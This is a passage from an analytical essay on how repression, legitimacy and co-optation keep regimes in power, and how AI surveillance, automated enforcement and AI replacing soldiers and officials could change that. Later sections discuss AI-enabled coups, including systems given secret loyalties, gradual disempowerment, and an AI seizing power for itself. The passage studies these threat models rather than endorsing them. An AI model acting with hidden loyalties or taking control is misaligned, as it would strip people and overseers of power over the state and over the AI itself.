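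That is much lower, but it would still be a majority. It also doesn't mean the Party is about to fall, because Kuran's theory depends on how people's limits are spread as well as on how many people are pretending. This makes the theory better at explaining a revolution afterwards than at predicting one. If a regime survives, its critics can always say the right spark hasn't come yet.

### Sharing the credit for survival

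Long-lived autocracies rarely depend on fear alone. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argues that they rest on three pillars: repression, legitimation and co-optation. Co-optation means buying the loyalty of important people with jobs, contracts or a share of power. An official may support the ruling party because it pays for his flat, he believes in its mission and he fears being punished if he leaves.

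This makes it hard to say what keeps such a regime in power. Suppose a regime survives any year in which either the army obeys orders or most people believe in its right to rule. If both are true for fifty years, the regime would have lasted just as long with only one of them. If it needs both, losing either would have brought it down. Either way, it makes no sense to credit thirty of the fifty years to repression and twenty to legitimacy.

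Comparing many regimes doesn't solve the problem, because rulers choose their methods. A ruler who faces a hostile population is likely to use more repression and is also more likely to fall. Repression could then appear to shorten the lives of regimes that it was prolonging. Belief in a regime's legitimacy may also result from its survival, since people who have lived under one government all their lives may come to see it as the natural order, however it began.

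Events that remove only one reason for compliance are more informative. Through most of the Cold War, communist governments in Eastern Europe could rely on Soviet troops to save them, as in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that he would no longer send troops. Within months, the ruling parties had lost their monopoly on power in most of the region. Most people's opinion of these governments had probably changed much less than the risk of opposing them. This is good evidence that fear of force had been essential to compliance, although economic failure had weakened the regimes too.

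Other communist governments survived the loss of Soviet support. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2022) point out that the governments of China, Vietnam and Cuba had come to power through their own violent revolutions. They argue that years of fighting produced united leaders and loyal armies, and destroyed rival centres of power such as independent churches and landowners. This explanation combines legitimacy and fear. A Cuban officer who had fought beside Fidel Castro might obey him out of conviction, and the government could rely on such officers to frighten everyone else into obeying.

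So the loyalty of a few people may matter more to a regime's survival than the opinion of the whole population. Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to insiders, such as their own officers, rather than to popular uprisings. In Syria, the length of the Assad family's rule did not show how strong its government was by late 2024. The family had governed for more than fifty years, mostly with great brutality, but the government fell in less than two weeks as rebels advanced and many of its soldiers stopped fighting.

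Long-lived democracies are the obvious evidence that legitimacy makes regimes last, but their wealth may also explain their survival. Adam Przeworski and colleagues (2000), in *Democracy and Development*, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Wealth may help democracies survive by making people content with their government, or by giving everyone too much to lose from a civil war. A fair test would compare equally rich countries that faced similar crises and differed only in whether citizens believed in their government's right to rule, but few such cases exist.

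## What the comparison implies for control held by AI systems

The evidence about AI and political control comes from human governments that use AI alongside ordinary police and officials, because no AI system governs a country and no small group rules one mainly through AI. Predictions about a ruler who relied on AI for nearly everything are inferences from the methods people have used to rule one another, and AI could change some of the conditions that made those methods work.

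### When watching people is cheap

A felt duty to obey saves a ruler money partly because it reduces the need for paid inspectors. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) claims that AI brings "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of mass surveillance, though it bases this on a review of other research, not a measurement. In the earlier cost model, making monitoring ten times cheaper would reduce its cost per head from 100 × *p* to 10 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of punishment. The table shows the ruler's total cost per head if nothing else changed.

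| Compliance and monitoring cost | No felt duty | Felt duty of 40 | Saving from duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, monitoring at 100 × *p* | 63 | 35 | 28 |
| 90%, monitoring at 10 × *p* | 22.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100%, monitoring at 100 × *p* | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 100%, monitoring at 10 × *p* | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At 90% compliance, creating legitimacy is now worthwhile only if it costs less than 10 a head. But the ruler has little reason to stop at 90%. Without a sense of duty among his subjects, he spends 22.5 at that level, of which 18 goes on punishing offenders. Watching people closely enough that nobody offends costs only 5. If he watches them that closely, a duty worth 40 saves him only 2 a head, so he would not drop a levy worth 30 a head to win it.

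These numbers are invented, and they include no false accusations by the system. If the system led the ruler to punish 1% of the people who obeyed, at a cost of 400 each, the total cost would rise by 4 per person, nearly as much as the cost of monitoring everyone. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because people gain less by obeying if the ruler may punish them anyway.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automation can make accusations easier to make without making them accurate. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income people had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who was unemployed for half the year and earned $26,000 in the other half appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. She could then get a bill for benefits she had been entitled to.

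According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), the scheme presumed its debts were correct, so welfare recipients had to disprove them. The paper argues that automation hid the harm from ministers, and that the policy lasted long after a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints. We can't know how long a manual version would have lasted, but checking each case by hand would have limited how many wrong bills the government could send.

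Cheap monitoring would also weaken the claim that legitimacy lasts longer than fear. Oregon laid off a third of its highway troopers because it was short of money, and British drivers stopped fearing the breathalyser as they learned how seldom the police used it. Governments would have less reason to cut a camera network that cost little to run. If the network caught most offenders, experience would confirm people's fear rather than reduce it.

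That is an inference from human policing, and it depends on the network continuing to work. If the network failed and everyone knew, only a sense of duty would keep people in the model complying. A ruler might therefore still want some legitimacy in case the network failed, even if it no longer helped him much from day to day.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local governments' facial-recognition AI purchases with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Police agencies bought more AI in the quarter after unrest. The places with the most unrest would therefore tend to have the most AI, so a simple comparison between places could make AI look ineffective even if it worked.

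Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which no official controls. Conditions such as thunderstorms affect how likely people are to protest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested if weather that usually goes with unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the joint stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the effect was smaller simply because places with more AI were richer or better run.

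The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly uncertain, since it was significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases weren't random, so cities that bought more AI may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues got nearly the same result when they allowed for changes in police hiring, but they couldn't allow for every such change. They also caution against attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

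The study is evidence that AI can help a government keep people from acting against it together. Fewer protests don't show that people had become more loyal, or even that they broke fewer laws. In the village of ten people that illustrated Timur Kuran's theory of revolutions, the police could stop the chain of protest by removing the first protester before anyone saw her. The other eight who hated the regime would hate it as much as before. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) makes the related point about censorship that public information matters under repression because it helps people judge what other citizens know and are likely to do.

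The Chinese data also give some evidence that AI saves labour. A year after buying it, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Firms that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, so a government's demand for tools of control may make later ones better or cheaper. But the study didn't calculate the total cost of control, and people still had to analyse what the cameras recorded.

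### Why AI surveillance makes mistakes

A government that uses AI to predict trouble has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are organising a protest. A system with a low threshold might find 90 of them but also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 100 innocent people but find just 50 organisers.

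Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that governments using AI to identify threats face an unavoidable choice. A low threshold for acting on suspicion creates a backlash among people wrongly targeted, while a high one misses real threats. They think China has responded by swinging between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. But a more accurate system would make both errors rarer, and police can respond to a weak suspicion with a phone call instead of an arrest. The dilemma probably makes AI repression harder but not unworkable.

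Fear can also deprive a system of the information it needs. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People under repression hide their views, which leaves fewer examples of dissent for an AI system to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people invent puns and coded phrases to get past censors, although a government could try to replace the missing data with posts from foreign platforms. The problem affects systems meant to detect people's opinions much more than cameras that only identify drivers who run red lights.

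China also still relies on many people to keep order. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* lists neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, and notes that the government's control of the digital world has not given it full control of what people do offline. China is therefore evidence about adding AI to a large human organisation, and we can only guess how well AI would keep order without one.

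### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Suppose a ruler has 100 soldiers and needs 60 of them to obey an order to fire on a crowd. If 41 refuse, the crackdown fails. If he replaces 50 soldiers with machines that always obey, he needs only 10 of the remaining 50 to obey. With 60 machines, he doesn't need any soldiers to agree. So AI could remove most of this check on rulers well before it replaced every soldier.

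*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group might take advantage of this. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to existing dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. Dictators would no longer need this coalition if AI systems that followed their commands could do its work.

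*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state without anyone planning it. It cites Levi's point that states depend on willing compliance, and describes three things citizens contribute. Workers pay taxes, so a government has reason to keep them educated and productive. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government can't mistreat that population too badly. Officials and judges can use discretion when they interpret the law. If AI took over this work, a government could ignore people whose cooperation it once needed.

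States that live on oil revenue are the closest real comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long shared oil money through public jobs and subsidies. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still think their acquiescence is worth paying for. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

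Oil states still need human soldiers and officials. A ruler who needed neither taxes nor soldiers would have less reason to share his income, and no historical case shows what he would do.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as too passive. He thinks they describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that would slow AI down. People might resist long before they lose power, because they expect to lose it. This seems a strong objection to any prediction that society will drift into disempowerment unopposed. It is weaker against the claim that resistance will get harder, because strikes and mutinies worked in the past partly because rulers needed the people who took part. Opposition would therefore matter most while rulers still need those people.

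*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone claiming that it would be permanent has to explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. For elections and courts, the explanation would presumably be that nobody could make the ruler obey them, which again depends on who carries out the ruler's orders.

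### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI systems has to trust those systems. One online commenter on the coup argument objected that a coup leader would have to rely on AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to keep it in check, so the AI might take power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) also argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because a state can't put an AI agent on trial or in jail. It adds that states will still have to manage social and labour relations as human labour loses its value, but that the traditional political methods will become outdated.

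The point about jail shows only that a ruler can't control AI by the methods in Becker's model. He might still be able to test a system, retrain it or switch it off. Whether these measures would work on a very capable system is a technical question, which we can't answer from studies of how humans respond to punishment.

AI systems might also refuse to help. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, paraphrases a passage saying that Claude should resist helping anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

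An instruction like this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and a government could use a different model whose developer gave it no such instruction. Among 100 soldiers, a few brave ones may refuse an order first and encourage the rest to refuse, but 100 copies of one model would probably nearly all make the same decision. That could stop a crackdown completely or not at all, depending on how the model was trained.

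For now, a ruler who relied on AI systems for control would still need engineers, data analysts and people to run power stations, so the group whose loyalty he needs would shrink but not disappear. Svolik's finding that insiders brought down most dictators who lost power unconstitutionally suggests that even a small group could be dangerous to him, though it would also be cheaper to pay well.

### Accepting decisions made by algorithms

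Some rulers might still want people to believe that an AI system is entitled to their obedience. Experiments suggest that whether people believe this depends on what the system decides. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people considered an algorithm about as fair as a human manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring staff and evaluating their performance. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found in 2020 that people objected to algorithms in personnel decisions because they thought that reducing a person to numbers left out context. An applicant might accept that an algorithm isn't biased against her and still feel that it fails to take account of who she is.

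Ratings of an algorithm's fairness also depend on which questions researchers ask. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) measured procedural fairness by asking whether hiring or bail decisions were consistent, free of bias, ethical and based on accurate information. These questions cover Tyler's idea of neutrality better than they cover voice or respect. A person could therefore rate an algorithm highly on them and still say that it hadn't listened to her.

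People seem more likely to see a decision as fair when it is explained to them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a study in which clear, individual reasons had this effect for both human and automated decisions, and significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two.

Human involvement helps as well. In a large experiment with hypothetical cases, Christoph Kern and colleagues (2022) found that when an algorithm made a recommendation and a human made the final decision, people considered this as fair as a decision made mainly by a human. They thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair. But a human reviewer may make decisions more acceptable without making them better. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, participants were more willing to use an algorithm to help them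 make predictions if they could adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the results less accurate.

A government could use an AI system to give people a hearing cheaply, since the system can hold millions of conversations at once. People might think this was fairer than having no hearing, even if the government ignored what they said. In a 1990 experiment, E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students targets for a task. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure was fairest, but those who could speak only after it was final still thought it was fairer than those who couldn't speak at all. This fits the idea that people value a hearing as a sign of their standing, and it suggests that a ruler could exploit this. We don't know whether an empty hearing by a machine would have the same effect, or whether the effect would last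 once people realised that what they said made no difference.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) ran the experiment closest to the case of an AI ruler. They asked 572 people about European Union policy decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Respondents tended to regard the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought citizens had more say when politicians decided alone.

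Attitudes like these may be a poor guide to whether people would obey an AI system. Perceived legitimacy is only weakly related to compliance even with human authorities, and most of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary decisions. The findings may also become outdated quickly, since people who grow up with capable AI could see it differently.

Distrust of an automated system doesn't necessarily lead to open resistance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which some citizens lose faith in automated welfare decisions and demand that the system be abolished, as Dutch campaigners did with a fraud-detection system called SyRI. Other citizens become resigned, and would presumably keep complying.

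### Promises by an AI ruler

An AI system that caught nearly every tax cheat would give Levi's conditional taxpayers good reason to think that their neighbours were paying too. But in her theory they must also trust the ruler, and that could become harder, because a ruler who relies less on his subjects has less to lose by breaking his word. Suppose he can gain 50 by breaking a promise, and his subjects would respond by withholding contributions worth 20 a year for ten years. He would lose 200, so he keeps the promise. If automation reduced the value of those contributions to 3 a year, he would lose only 30 and do better to break it.

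An AI system that ruled for itself might have some advantages over a human. It wouldn't grow old, so it might look further ahead, and Levi expects rulers who do so to take less from their subjects now. But patience makes a ruler keep promises only if the ruler will need something from the subjects later. An AI system could also publish the rules it follows and let people test them. That would reassure people only if they could check that the published system was the one in charge and that nobody could replace it overnight.

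For an AI ruler, the equivalent of letting a parliament control the budget might be dividing control of the system among several independent bodies, any of which could stop it. This would work only if the ruler couldn't overpower those bodies, so someone other than the ruler would still have to hold real power.

### Whether manufactured belief would last

A ruler who can't earn trust might try to create it with propaganda. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes three kinds of censorship distinguished by the political scientist Margaret Roberts: frightening people away from information, making it awkward to find, and flooding them with other material. Obvious censorship can backfire by drawing attention to what it hides. It can also have a "gateway effect", as when China blocked Instagram in 2014 and people who installed software to get around the block could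 then reach other banned sites. AI seems best suited to flooding, because it can produce large amounts of material aimed at particular readers, who may not notice that anything is missing.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change beliefs for more than a few minutes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the system mostly gave people accurate evidence against a false belief. A ruler would need to sustain a belief for decades, perhaps against what people could see for themselves.

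The communist governments of Eastern Europe, Beetham's example, controlled the press and still lost their legitimacy, which is a reason to doubt that belief in legitimacy can be manufactured. An AI system that chose nearly everything people read might do better, since readers would have less to compare their government with. It would still have trouble hiding food shortages or a neighbour's arrest. The poll tax and *Dobbs* also suggest that one hated decision can quickly damage support that took decades to build. Manufactured belief would probably need continual upkeep, as deterrence does, although AI might make that upkeep easy.

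### Formal measures of power

Some researchers define power mathematically, as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. One measure, empowerment, is based on how many different future states an agent's actions can reach. In the simplest case, a ruler who can impose any one of eight policies has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. If the model assumes that everyone obeys, he has three bits whether his subjects are loyal or terrified, and whether controlling them costs him 5 a head or 63. If the model allows for his subjects refusing six of the policies, he has only one bit. If it also includes his budget, he may be able to impose a policy for a month but not for ten years. These measures therefore reflect the cost of control and the withdrawal of consent only if the model includes them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the consequences of concentrated power depend partly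 on whether people can contest decisions and on who holds authority in practice. A single number for everyone's combined power could hide this, because a society where many people can challenge decisions might have the same total as one where only a few can.
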